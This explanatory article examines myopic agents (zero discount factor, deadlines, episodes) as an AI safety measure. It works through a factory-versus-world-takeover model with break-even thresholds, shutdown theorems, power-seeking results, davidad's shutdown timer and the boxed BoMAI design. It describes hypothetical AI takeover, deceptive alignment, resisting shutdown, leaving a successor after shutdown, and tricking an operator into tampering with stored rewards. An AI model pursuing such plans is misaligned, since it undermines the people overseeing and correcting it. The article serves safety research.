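# Myopia as an AI safety measure: agents that give future reward no weight

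## What it means to discount future reward to zero

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Most reinforcement learning aims to maximize total reward over many actions, but a myopic agent chooses each action for its immediate reward and gives no weight to later reward. Since 2019, a number of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have considered myopia as a safety measure. They reason that a myopic system would run a factory today rather than spend months preparing to take over the world, because the takeover would bring reward only at the end. However, "myopia" can refer to several distinct properties, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

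### Agents, steps, episodes and policies

The usual vocabulary comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, defines the agent as whatever learns and makes the decisions, and the environment as everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

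Some tasks break up naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. When one episode ends, the environment resets, and the next begins independently of how the last one went. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, have no natural end.

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. Each can earns a reward of 1, recharging earns 0, and running out of power and needing rescue earns −3. Suppose that searching brings in two cans per step, waiting brings in one, and searching on a low battery has a 50% chance of draining it. The expected reward for the present step is 1 for waiting, 0 for recharging and −0.5 for searching. A robot that considers only the present step will wait. The expected rewards are the same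 at the next step, so it waits again and never recharges. A robot that counts later reward goes to the charger, because a full battery lets it return to collecting two cans per step.

### The discounted sum

How much later reward counts depends on a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. An agent that expects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, starting with the present step, values the whole stream at

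G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by γ again. Discounting is useful partly because the undiscounted total can be infinite in a task that never ends, whereas with γ below 1 the sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. For instance, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, 2 for γ = 0.5 and 1 for γ = 0. This figure is also roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks.

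An agent with γ near 1 is patient, meaning it will give up reward now for more later. A zero-discount agent has γ = 0, so every term of the sum after the first is zero. The table shows the value of three reward streams at different discount factors.

| Stream | Rewards at steps 0 to 5 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
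| B | 8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 23.8 | **14** | 8 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | **95.1** | 3.1 | 0 |

The patient agent takes C, accepting five steps without reward to get 100 at the end. At γ = 0.5, that 100 is halved five times, to about 3, so B has the highest value. The agent with γ = 0 compares only the immediate rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and takes A.

A large enough future reward can sway an agent with any discount factor above zero, but an agent with a discount factor of exactly zero ignores future rewards of any size. With γ = 0.01, for example, a reward five steps away counts for one ten-billionth of its face value. If the last reward in stream C were a trillion, the agent would still value it at 100 and prefer C to A. The difference between zero and a very small discount factor matters if the future reward is control of the world.

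A zero-discount agent is also indifferent to the future, not averse to it. Stream A would still have a value of 10 at γ = 0 if it ended in a reward or a penalty of 100. Sutton and Barto warn in their chapter that maximising immediate reward can reduce access to later reward. If each action affected only its own immediate reward, the short-sighted policy would also earn the largest long-run total, but in general this isn't guaranteed.

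An agent with a discount factor of zero can still understand the later consequences of its actions. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on applying myopia to language models, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) write the ordinary objective as the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. The myopic objective keeps only the immediate reward, which they equate with setting γ = 0 or using an effective horizon of one step. They point out that an agent with this objective might know how to set up an exploit that yields reward later but have no reason to do it.

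### Two meanings of "discount rate"

Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate", so in their usage a rate of zero means giving future reward no weight. They describe an agent with γ = 0 as "myopic".

Economists use "discount rate" for a different quantity, usually written ρ (rho), which measures how fast value falls with delay. It is related to the discount factor by γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A rate of 1% per period gives a discount factor of about 0.99, and a rate of 100% gives 0.5. A rate of zero gives a discount factor of 1, so an agent with a zero discount rate in the economist's sense cares as much about reward a century from now as about reward today. A discount factor of 0 would require an infinite rate.

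The phrase "a discount rate of zero" therefore describes the most short-sighted agent possible in machine learning and the most far-sighted in economics. Writers on alignment generally follow the machine-learning usage. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021), for example, uses "a time discount rate of zero" to describe agents that care only about the present. Calling γ the "discount factor" avoids the ambiguity.

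### Zero discount, deadlines and episodes

Two other designs besides the zero-discount agent are called myopic. A time-bounded agent counts reward in full up to a fixed deadline and ignores any reward after it. An agent with episodic myopia counts all reward within the current episode and none beyond it.

A convenient way of comparing them comes from Abram Demski, a researcher who set out in 2019 to pin the word down. Demski, in *IID vs Myopia*, the opening part of a post called *Defining Myopia*, describes an agent by how much the decision it makes at one step values the reward of another. Take a task of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, with one episode covering steps 0 to 4 and another covering steps 5 to 9, and with a deadline at the end of step 6. Each agent, at the moment of choosing, counts the following rewards:

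| Agent | Choosing at step 3 | Choosing at step 5 | Choosing at step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-discount | step 3 | step 5 | step 7 |
| Episodic | steps 3 and 4 | steps 5 to 9 | steps 7 to 9 |
| Time-bounded | steps 3 to 6 | steps 5 and 6 | none |

The episodic agent can plan, since it will accept a low reward at step 5 to get a high one at step 9. If an episode is a month of work, it can plan over a month. The time-bounded agent will also give up reward now for more later, as long as the later reward comes before its deadline. The zero-discount agent is the only one of the three that never trades reward at one step for reward at another.

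Demski suggests calling an agent myopic when its valuations are inconsistent over time, meaning that the weight it gives a particular reward depends on when it is deciding. An agent that discounts future reward to zero fits this definition, because at step 3 it gives the reward of step 5 no weight, and at step 5 it cares about nothing else. It therefore never makes an earlier decision in order to help a later one. An agent with a fixed deadline is not myopic by this definition, because it gives the same reward the same weight at every decision before the deadline. Demski also treats looking ahead and remembering as separate abilities, so a myopic agent can have a full memory of the past, and an agent with no memory can still plan.

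Much alignment writing deals with episodes, because training usually counts reward only until the end of an episode and applies any discount factor only to the steps within it. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, discusses "beyond-episode goals", which extend past the period over which training pressures a system to optimise. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section also published separately, Carlsmith calls this period the "incentivized episode" to distinguish it from other things that people call an episode.

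A single text can mix the two usages. Xu and Hubinger test for zero-discount behaviour with an imaginary button that gives an agent +1 in the present episode and −10 in the next one. An agent that cares only about the present presses it, and a patient agent does not. A reader objected that rewards are not supposed to carry over between episodes, and that the post later refers to "timesteps". The reply was that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, to expose a concern for the future that would otherwise stay hidden. If every episode is one step long, zero discount and episodic myopia are equivalent.

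### How long a step lasts

An agent with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) gives weight only to the reward from its current step, and its designers decide what counts as a step. In the textbook definition, steps need not be fixed intervals of real time. An action can be as small as setting the voltage on a robot's motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school. The reward that counts may therefore arrive within a fraction of a second for an agent that sets voltages, or several years later, when the degree is over, for one that chooses between degrees.

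Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account in its next action. In one of their experiments, a language model writes a set of tests for a program in one step and the program itself in the next, though each may run to many lines of code. The discount factor does not affect planning within a step. Even at γ = 0, for example, the penalty for running flat counts against the office robot searching on a low battery, because the penalty falls within the same step.

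Short time steps do not rule out harmful plans either. In a comment on an early post about myopia, Demski imagined a system with a one-second horizon that uses up the world's resources in the first half second because this helps it in the second half. The horizon would have to be too short for any such plan, and Demski asked how short that was.

### Myopic training and myopic goals

The formulas so far describe what an ideal agent maximises. The designers of a neural network choose a training process, which reinforces some behaviour and discourages the rest, but they do not write goals into the network. Any goals it may have are a by-product of training.

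Myopic training reinforces each action according to its own immediate reward only. Suppose a system takes ten steps to write a program and earns a reward at the tenth, when the program works. Ordinary training also reinforces the nine earlier steps, while myopic training reinforces only the tenth unless someone rewards the others separately. A system has myopic goals if it cares only about the present step. Xu and Hubinger, who use the term "myopic cognition", say that myopic training might produce it but is not sufficient, and that it was unclear when they wrote precisely what myopic cognition is.

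This reflects a more general distinction between the reward that training gives and whatever the trained system is trying to achieve, which Xu and Hubinger call its "utility". The two can differ. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Both habits earned the same reward in training. A reward-seeker, by contrast, is a trained system that has come to pursue reward itself, so the discount factor used in training is at least a plausible guide to its own discount factor.

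An agent's goals can have a different time horizon from its training. Farquhar and colleagues note that agents trained myopically can still behave coherently over longer periods, much as language models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs. This coherence is weak evidence about goals, since a system might produce it without caring about anything beyond the next token. Experiments are needed to find out whether myopic training produces myopic goals.

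### How the term entered alignment writing

Reinforcement-learning researchers were already using the word "myopic" when people working on alignment took it up. Evan Hubinger's *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, August 2019) described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question put to it, without regard for long-term consequences. This definition is looser than γ = 0 because it refers to neither reward nor steps. Hubinger was interested in deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals afterwards. Such a system must have something to gain by cooperating now and defecting later, and Hubinger argued that a myopic agent has nothing to gain by doing so.

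Demski took up the subject that autumn on LessWrong, the forum where most of this discussion took place, posting *Partial Agency* in September 2019 and *Defining Myopia* in October. One reader commented on the second post that they had no idea what Demski meant by "myopia". Some months later Demski replied that the word had been a label for something still out of focus, and that any definition, including those in the post, was probably too hasty.

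Hubinger, commenting on the same post, wanted a stricter condition than discounting future reward to zero. An agent that cares only about present reward may still care about the state of the world at that moment, and so have a reason to change it. Hubinger preferred an agent whose goal concerns only its own output, not what that output causes.

By March 2021, Xu and Hubinger were calling agents with a discount factor of zero "time-limited myopic" and treating them as one case of a broader class. Their standard example was an agent that imitates a human. Because it gives later reward no weight, it would never imitate badly now to make its task easier later, for instance by giving the human a simple plan because it could more easily imitate the human following it.

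## Why a zero-discount agent would run the factory and not plan a takeover

Myopia could make an AI system safer because taking over the world would probably require a lot of time and resources at the start and bring rewards only at the end. An agent with a discount factor of zero gives those later rewards no weight, so they can't make up for what it spends at the start. A simple model shows how high the discount factor would have to be for a takeover to be worthwhile.

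### The factory and the takeover

Suppose an agent runs a factory that makes one unit a day, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each unit. Each time step is one day. The agent can keep the factory running, or it can close the factory and spend T days preparing to take over the world. It makes nothing while it prepares, but afterwards it has the world's resources and makes V units a day forever.

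For an agent with a discount factor γ below 1, the factory is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The takeover is worth nothing for T days. Then the same sum begins, multiplied by V and discounted by T days of delay:

γᵀV + γᵀ⁺¹V + γᵀ⁺²V + … = γᵀV/(1 − γ)

The two values have the same denominator, so the takeover is worth more only if γᵀV is greater than 1. Solving for γ gives the threshold

γ > V^(−1/T)

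If the takeover lasts 100 days and multiplies output by 10³⁰, the threshold for γ is 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. The switch is abrupt. At γ = 0.6, the agent values the takeover at about 65 million times the factory, and at γ = 0.4, at less than a billionth of the factory. Even if the attempt succeeds only one time in a million and otherwise leaves the agent with nothing, the threshold rises only from 0.50 to about 0.58.

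The same inequality gives the length of takeover at which an agent would be exactly undecided, again with V = 10³⁰:

| Discount factor | Break-even length of the takeover |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,873 days (about 19 years) |
| 0.9 | 656 days |
| 0.5 | 100 days |
| 0.1 | 30 days |
| 0.01 | 15 days |
| 0 | none: any delay of a step or more rules it out |

Even an agent that discounts future reward by 99% a day would start a takeover that took less than 15 days. Lowering the discount factor therefore makes fewer takeovers attractive, but only a factor of exactly zero rules out every takeover whose reward comes after the present step.

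The agent might not have to close the factory, of course. It could prepare in its spare capacity and give up only a fraction c of each day's output. The plan is then worthwhile if the discounted gain is larger than the discounted loss:

γᵀ(V − 1) > c(1 − γᵀ)

With c at one millionth, the threshold for the 100-day takeover falls to about 0.44. At γ = 0, the left side is zero and the right side is c, so the agent won't give up any reward today, even a millionth of a unit, for a later takeover, whatever the values of V and T.

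### The same estimate in half-lives

*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, a 2019 proposal by LessWrong user EulersApprentice, reaches the same figure in a different way. It proposes giving an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, a short half-life of utility, so that the value it places on a result halves with each fixed period of delay. The example is a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only aim is to make paperclips. With a short enough half-life, it would not make even a ten-minute phone call to launch a scheme that took half a year to produce results.

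The proposal's estimate of the gain from a takeover starts with the mass of the Earth, about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. Adding a couple of orders of magnitude for the advantage of working undisturbed brings it to roughly 10³⁰. That is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so 100 halvings cancel the gain, and a takeover is not worth starting if it takes more than 100 half-lives.

A half-life of h days corresponds to a discount factor of 2^(−1/h), so the factory inequality becomes T < h × log₂V. For V = 10³⁰, log₂V is 99.7, which puts the break-even length at about 100 half-lives. With a half-life of one day, γ is 0.5 and the break-even length is about 100 days, as in the table. With a half-life of one second, which EulersApprentice thought would keep civilisation safe, the agent would have to finish its takeover within about 100 seconds for it to be worthwhile.

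This estimate is not very sensitive to V, the size of the prize. Doubling V adds one half-life to the break-even length, and multiplying it by a trillion adds about 40. The length of the fastest possible takeover matters much more, and nobody knows it. With a discount factor of zero, neither quantity needs to be estimated, provided the takeover cannot yield its reward within a single step.

EulersApprentice intended the short half-life for prototypes. Developers could test a system while it was too impatient to threaten the world, then gradually lengthen the half-life as they grew more confident in its goals.

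### Resources, shutdown and deception

The factory inequality also applies to smaller plans than a takeover. Suppose the agent can spend today's output on a second machine that will double production from tomorrow. Here T = 1 and V = 2, so the agent buys the machine only if γ is above 0.5. A zero-discount agent never buys it. It also has no reason to save money, acquire computing power or make allies for later use, or even to maintain the machine it already owns.

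A zero-discount agent should also not resist shutdown, so long as the shutdown comes after the present step. Alignment researchers worry that an agent with almost any goal will want to stay switched on, because it can do more for the goal if it keeps running. Thornley (2024) proved in *The Shutdown Problem* that an agent able to interfere with its own shutdown button will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers it unpressed, and will try to cause the pressing if it prefers the opposite. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) connects that preference with what an agent expects to accomplish, since agents that think they can do more good by staying in operation will choose to prevent shutdown. A zero-discount agent gives no weight to anything it might accomplish after the present step, so it loses nothing it values from a later shutdown.

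Thornley's third theorem deals directly with patience. It concerns agents that are "minimally patient", meaning that in at least one case they accept less now for the sake of more later. Thornley illustrates it with an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts tomorrow to finding 50 today. Now suppose that unless it spends today disabling its shutdown button, it will be out of action tomorrow. It can have

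- 50 facts today, followed by shutdown, or
- no facts today, 101 tomorrow, and shutdown after that.

The agent regards being shut down tomorrow as no better or worse than finding nothing tomorrow and being shut down the day after. Its first option is therefore equivalent to finding 50 facts today and none tomorrow, which it already ranks below finding 101 tomorrow. So it gives up the 50 facts to disable the button. In general, more patient agents will give up more. The proof assumes that the agent can rank any two options, that its rankings are consistent and do not depend on which other options are available, and that only its success at each step and the time of shutdown matter to it.

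A zero-discount agent compares 50 facts with none and leaves the button alone. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not even minimally patient. Thornley considers impatience a promising way to keep agents shutdownable, although it makes them less useful, and says the key question is whether people can make tampering with the button require a bigger sacrifice than the agent will accept. An agent with γ = 0 will give up nothing now to affect a later shutdown, so any immediate sacrifice would be enough to deter it.

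Deceptive alignment has the same structure, since the system gives up something at every step of training and benefits only afterwards. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as sacrificing reward now for reward later, and infers that agents with a discount factor of zero should not engage in it. In the paper's button example, pressing the button gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Pressing is worth 1 − 10γ, where γ is the discount factor, so an agent presses if γ is below 0.1. Xu and Hubinger treat not pressing as the counterpart of deception.

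Pressing a button with those numbers would not prove that an agent has γ = 0, however. An agent with γ = 0.05 would also press it, yet by the factory calculation, it would still start a takeover that took less than 23 days. A larger penalty would make the test stricter. Xu and Hubinger also warn that in some cases, agents with no concern for later reward behave deceptively because of how they reason about copies of themselves or about which step they are in.

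### Power-seeking at different discount factors

The factory agent gains from a takeover because more resources always mean more units. Other goals might not reward control of the world in this way. Alexander Turner and co-authors proved a set of theorems about whether most goals favour gaining power, and the discount factor appears explicitly in them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study environments with a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward. The agent knows how the environment works and follows the best possible policy. Instead of fixing one reward function, they ask what the best policy looks like across many. They define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

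POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward of s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward that the agent cannot affect because it is already in that state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

One of their examples has two rooms and a shutdown state. In the right-hand room there are two spots, and the agent can stay at either. In the left-hand room it can stay at one spot, but if it visits the other, it has to step straight back. After shutdown it can do nothing. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, their formulas give these values for an agent that is at a spot where it can stay:

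| State | Choices at the next step | POWER at γ = 0 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand room | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Left-hand room | 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Shutdown | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The column for γ = 0 illustrates a general result. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that POWER at a discount factor of zero is the expected reward of the best option available at the next step. (Strictly, this is the limit of POWER as γ approaches zero, since the formula divides by γ.) When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the better of two averages two thirds and a single one averages a half. The left-hand room's drawback appears only two steps ahead, so the rooms have equal POWER at γ = 0.

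Shutdown still has the lowest score at γ = 0, but a zero-discount agent does not act on the difference. The POWER of a state measures what the agent could get after reaching it, while an agent with γ = 0 chooses its next state only by that state's reward. Turner and colleagues point out that if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to choose the left-hand or the right-hand room.

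A larger environment makes the effect of patience clearer. Suppose an agent must choose between permanent shutdown and a corridor leading to 99 rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. Each place, including the shutdown state, has a random reward from the same range. With γ = 0, the agent ignores the rooms and compares only shutdown with the corridor, so it chooses shutdown half the time. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's own reward stops mattering and the agent heads for the best of 100 final states, which are shutdown and the 99 rooms, so it chooses shutdown one time in a hundred.

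The equal chances at γ = 0 depend on Turner's assumptions that rewards are independent and vary continuously, that each action always has the same outcome, and that each course of action is the single best one for some reward function. If an action can lead to either of two states at random, some choices can be more likely than others even when γ is close to zero.

The main theorems are about what holds for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. If one action leads to everything that another leads to, or an equivalent of it, and possibly more, then under certain conditions on the layout of the environment, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. What this implies about patience depends on the discount factor:

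- For every γ from 0 to 1, the action that keeps more options open does at least as well in this count. A tie is possible.
- For γ strictly between 0 and 1, it does better in at least some cases, if the extra options include one that is uniquely best for some reward function.
- At γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, the best policies tend to avoid shutdown whenever several other lasting states are available. In the game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, because death leads to a single final screen and survival leads to thousands of possible outcomes.
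- For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this.

These results support the factory argument. A patient agent's incentive to keep options open does not depend on its having an unusual goal, and the theorems allow that incentive to vanish when γ = 0. They do not show that it always vanishes, since an action can also offer more or better rewards at the very next step.

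### How far the theorems carry

Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks are rarely fully observable, that trained systems rarely find the best policy, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner has since become more critical. In a May 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a forum post on the theorems, Turner calls the post technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems describe an agent that maximises its reward function, which a trained system may not do. For the same reason, the factory calculation applies to a trained system only if that system actually has the discount factor the calculation assumes.

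In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. One objection is that "power" in the theorems means an agent's ability to achieve its goals, which an agent could seek in order to help people. The agent would be dangerous only if it wanted power enough to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Thorstad makes a comparison with money, which is useful for many of Thorstad's own goals but does not imply that Thorstad would rob a bank.

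Thorstad also objects to the counting of options. Suppose the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either adding Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad adds that we learn little about any particular agent by shuffling its rewards. For example, if someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, it is not just by luck that these values aren't swapped.

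If Thorstad is right, patience alone does not make an agent dangerous, and setting γ to zero removes a smaller risk than the theorems suggest. These objections apply less to the factory example, because it does not rely on counting goals. It assumes an agent that cares only about output and describes what that agent would do at each level of patience. It is unclear how likely developers are to build such an agent.

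*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also gives some support for taking the extreme case seriously. It proves that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power, so knowing that an agent seeks power does not always help predict its behaviour. But it argues that such predictions are more reliable when the agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, as the agent in the factory example does.

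### Indifference and aversion

A zero-discount agent has no reason either to begin a slow takeover or to avoid one. Suppose the factory agent can buy electricity from two suppliers. Both contracts let it make one unit today, but the second will also give it control of the regional power grid next month. An agent with any discount factor γ above zero prefers the second contract if it can use the grid to raise output. The agent with γ = 0 values both contracts at exactly 1, so its choice depends on something other than its concern for reward, such as a habit left over from training or the order in which it considers the offers.

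The same indifference applies to harm in general. The agent would not give up any output to warn its operators that another system was planning a takeover, or to prevent an accident that its own work would cause next week. In the discussion of the 2019 proposal, one objection was that a very impatient AI might throw a brick at someone because it wanted to throw a brick, without caring where it would land two seconds later. EulersApprentice accepted this, arguing that a thrown brick was better than an AI patient enough to take over the world, and that it would give the developers evidence of what was wrong with the system's goals.

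Because the agent is indifferent, a very small immediate penalty would deter it. If signing the second contract reduced today's reward by a thousandth of a unit, the agent would choose the first. A patient agent with γ = 0.99 would value the 100-day takeover at about 3.7 × 10³¹ units, and a one-off penalty would have to exceed that to deter it. But a zero-discount agent is just as sensitive to small immediate gains, and would sign the second contract if doing so increased today's reward by a thousandth of a unit.

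## Deadlines instead of discounting: agents that stop caring after a set time

An agent that gives future reward no weight would never buy a machine that doubles its output starting tomorrow. A time-bounded agent might, if the extra output comes before its deadline. Taking over the world would presumably take much longer than most useful jobs, so a deadline of minutes or hours could rule out a takeover while still letting the agent plan its work.

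Suppose the factory agent has a deadline at the end of day 10, and a successful takeover again yields 10³⁰ units a day. The table compares four plans the agent could begin on day 1.

| Plan | Reward on day 1 | Reward by the end of day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1 | 10 |
| Spend day 1 on a second machine | 0 | 18 |
| Takeover lasting 9 days | 0 | 10³⁰ |
| Takeover lasting 100 days | 0 | 0 |

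The zero-discount agent looks only at the first column of rewards and runs the factory. The time-bounded agent would buy the machine if no takeover were possible within nine days. It gains nothing from the 100-day takeover, however large the prize, whereas a larger prize could sway an agent with a discount factor between 0 and 1. With a deadline, developers need to know only how long the fastest takeover would take, but they need some confidence in that estimate, because the agent gives full weight to a prize that arrives even a day before the deadline.

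### Reward that depends on the clock

Most theoretical work on reinforcement learning assumes a reward function that never changes and a constant discount factor. The constant factor makes sense because, if an agent weights reward only by how far away it is, any other pattern of weights will lead it to change its mind as time passes, and others can exploit the reversals.

In 2022 an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad pointed out that an agent with a clock has more freedom. Its reward function can be different at every step:

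U = R₀(h₀) + R₁(h₁) + R₂(h₂) + …

Here hₜ is what happens at step t, including the agent's action, and Rₜ is the reward function for that step. The functions can vary in almost any way as long as the total stays finite. The agent remains consistent because the weight of a reward depends on its date, not on when the agent decides. At both 9:00 and 9:05, the agent assigns the same value to a shirt folded at 9:07.

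A deadline is a reward function that runs for a set number of steps. Designers can also join two such functions in sequence, so the agent earns reward under R₁ for the first τ₁ steps and under R₂ for the next τ₂. The agent knows both from the start and plans for both. davidad, who presented the proposal as useful but probably not new, uses this sequence to build a shutdown timer.

### The timer and its proof

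The first reward function, R₁, covers the task. At each step it pays at least L and at most H, so over τ₁ steps the best and worst possible performances differ by

D = τ₁(H − L)

The second function, R₂, can last for a single step. It is 0 if the agent has shut down and −C × D if the agent is still running, where C is a number above 1 that the designers choose. The penalty for still running after the deadline is therefore C times the most reward the agent could get from the whole task.

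From this it follows that an optimal agent shuts down in time with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C. The proof assumes that at least one policy is certain to shut the agent down by the deadline. Even if that policy does the task as badly as possible, it earns L at each step and pays no penalty, for a total of τ₁L. Now take a policy that shuts down in time with probability p. At best it earns H at every step, so its expected total is no more than

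τ₁H − (1 − p) × C × D

If p is below 1 − 1/C, then (1 − p) × C is above 1, and the total is below τ₁H − D, which equals τ₁L. This policy therefore does worse than the one that is certain to shut down, so it cannot be optimal.

A laundry-folding robot, for example, might work for ten one-minute steps and earn between 0 and 1 at each, so D is 10. With C = 100, the penalty for missing the deadline is 1,000, and the robot shuts down in time with a probability of at least 99%. The probability can be below 100% because risking a late shutdown sometimes lets the robot do the task better. It might accept a 0.5% risk of missing the deadline, an expected penalty of 5, if this raised its reward for folding from 2 to 10. If stopping on time doesn't reduce its reward for folding, the best policy is to stop on time with certainty.

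Tampering with the clock would not help the robot, because it judges the plan by its current reward function, and a slow clock would lead it to work past the true deadline and incur the penalty. Training such an agent is also fairly simple in principle. The usual algorithms learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Here the estimate also takes the current time as an input, and it is zero once both reward functions have ended.

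### The laundry robot's ten minutes

The laundry robot is davidad's example. If taking over the world needs at least a day, a robot with ten minutes has no reason to begin, but it still has a reason to protect itself during those ten minutes. Suppose it could spend two minutes making sure nobody switched it off. It would lose a fifth of its folding time, so the precaution is worthwhile if the robot thinks there is more than a 20% chance that someone will otherwise switch it off at the start. If people could switch it off only in the last two minutes, the precaution would never be worthwhile, because it would take as much time as it could save.

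An agent with a million minutes of work ahead of it would take the same precaution for a risk of two in a million. If an agent has no deadline and could gain the resources of the universe, davidad notes, even a tiny chance of shutdown can be enough reason to neglect its task and take over the world. A deadline limits how much trouble the agent will take to protect itself, though it doesn't remove the motive.

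In davidad's view, the main obstacle to using the idea in practice was that a system might behave well under the timer in training but turn out to have longer-term goals in new situations.

### Unreliable clocks and control after shutdown

One reader of the proposal objected that an agent unsure of the time would keep working in case its clock was wrong. That is correct for an agent with a deadline but no penalty for running late, because it loses nothing by working past the deadline and may gain something if the deadline is still ahead. A penalty gives the agent a reason to stop early. For the laundry robot with C = 100, one more minute of folding is worth at most 1 and running late reduces its reward by 1,000, so it should stop as soon as it thinks there is more than about one chance in a thousand that its time is up.

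But a heavy penalty gives the agent a reason to make very sure that it has shut down. Another reader pointed out that if the agent expects to be even slightly unsure of this, it has an incentive to keep some control over the world after its own shutdown, when the designers wanted it to have none. For example, it might leave behind a second system to switch it off if the first attempt failed.

In reply, davidad cited the proof's assumption that some policy shuts the agent down with certainty, in which case the agent needs no insurance. The reader answered that no such policy exists, because a careful reasoner gives nothing in the physical world a probability of exactly 1. davidad agreed that a cosmic ray could upset any computer and that an agent that understood its own hardware might realise this, but argued that as long as C was not too large, the small improvement in reliability would probably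 not make building a successor worthwhile.

Some arithmetic supports this reply. Suppose that even the most reliable policy fails to shut down with probability δ. The same proof then gives a shutdown probability of at least 1 − 1/C − δ, which is only slightly weaker. But the agent's expected loss from a failed shutdown is δ × C × D, and the larger this loss is, the more reward the agent would give up to insure against it. If δ is one in a million and C is 100, the laundry robot expects to lose a thousandth of a unit, the reward for 0.06 seconds of folding. If C is a million, it expects to lose 10 units, the most it could earn in ten minutes. Raising C therefore improves the theoretical guarantee but also strengthens the agent's motive to build something that outlasts the deadline.

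The reader was not satisfied, because the argument assumes that insurance uses up time or effort the agent could put to better use. A robot that finishes folding after five minutes has five minutes to spare and would use them to pursue even a tiny gain. Davidad thought it might help if the agent used as little energy as possible once its reward reached the maximum.

A deadline also gives an agent no reason of its own to avoid building a successor that has no deadline, and a patient agent might reward it for building one.

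### Boxed Myopic AI

A ten-minute deadline keeps the laundry robot from attempting a takeover only if any takeover would take longer than that. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) avoid having to estimate how long a takeover would take by shutting the agent in a room. Their design, Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), is a theoretical agent that maximises its total reward within one episode and ignores every later episode.

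The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator comes back, starts it and is locked in. A time limit keeps an episode from lasting forever.

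The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then the episode is over and the operator has already entered every reward the agent cares about. Nothing that happens outside can raise that reward, so the agent has no reason to seek power there, however quick a takeover might be. The design needs both the room and the end of the episode. An agent that wasn't confined to the room could act on the outside world during a long episode and collect the benefit before it ended. If the episode continued after the operator left, the agent could persuade the operator to do something outside that would bring it more reward later.

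The room lets the agent plan over a whole episode without giving it a stake in the outside world. It may still seek power inside the room. For instance, it has a reason to persuade the operator not to open the door early.

#### Why the room is not quite enough

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and someone could alter that memory later. The agent might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually change the stored numbers. Whether it tries depends on whether it believes its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two hypotheses fit all of the agent's experience equally well.

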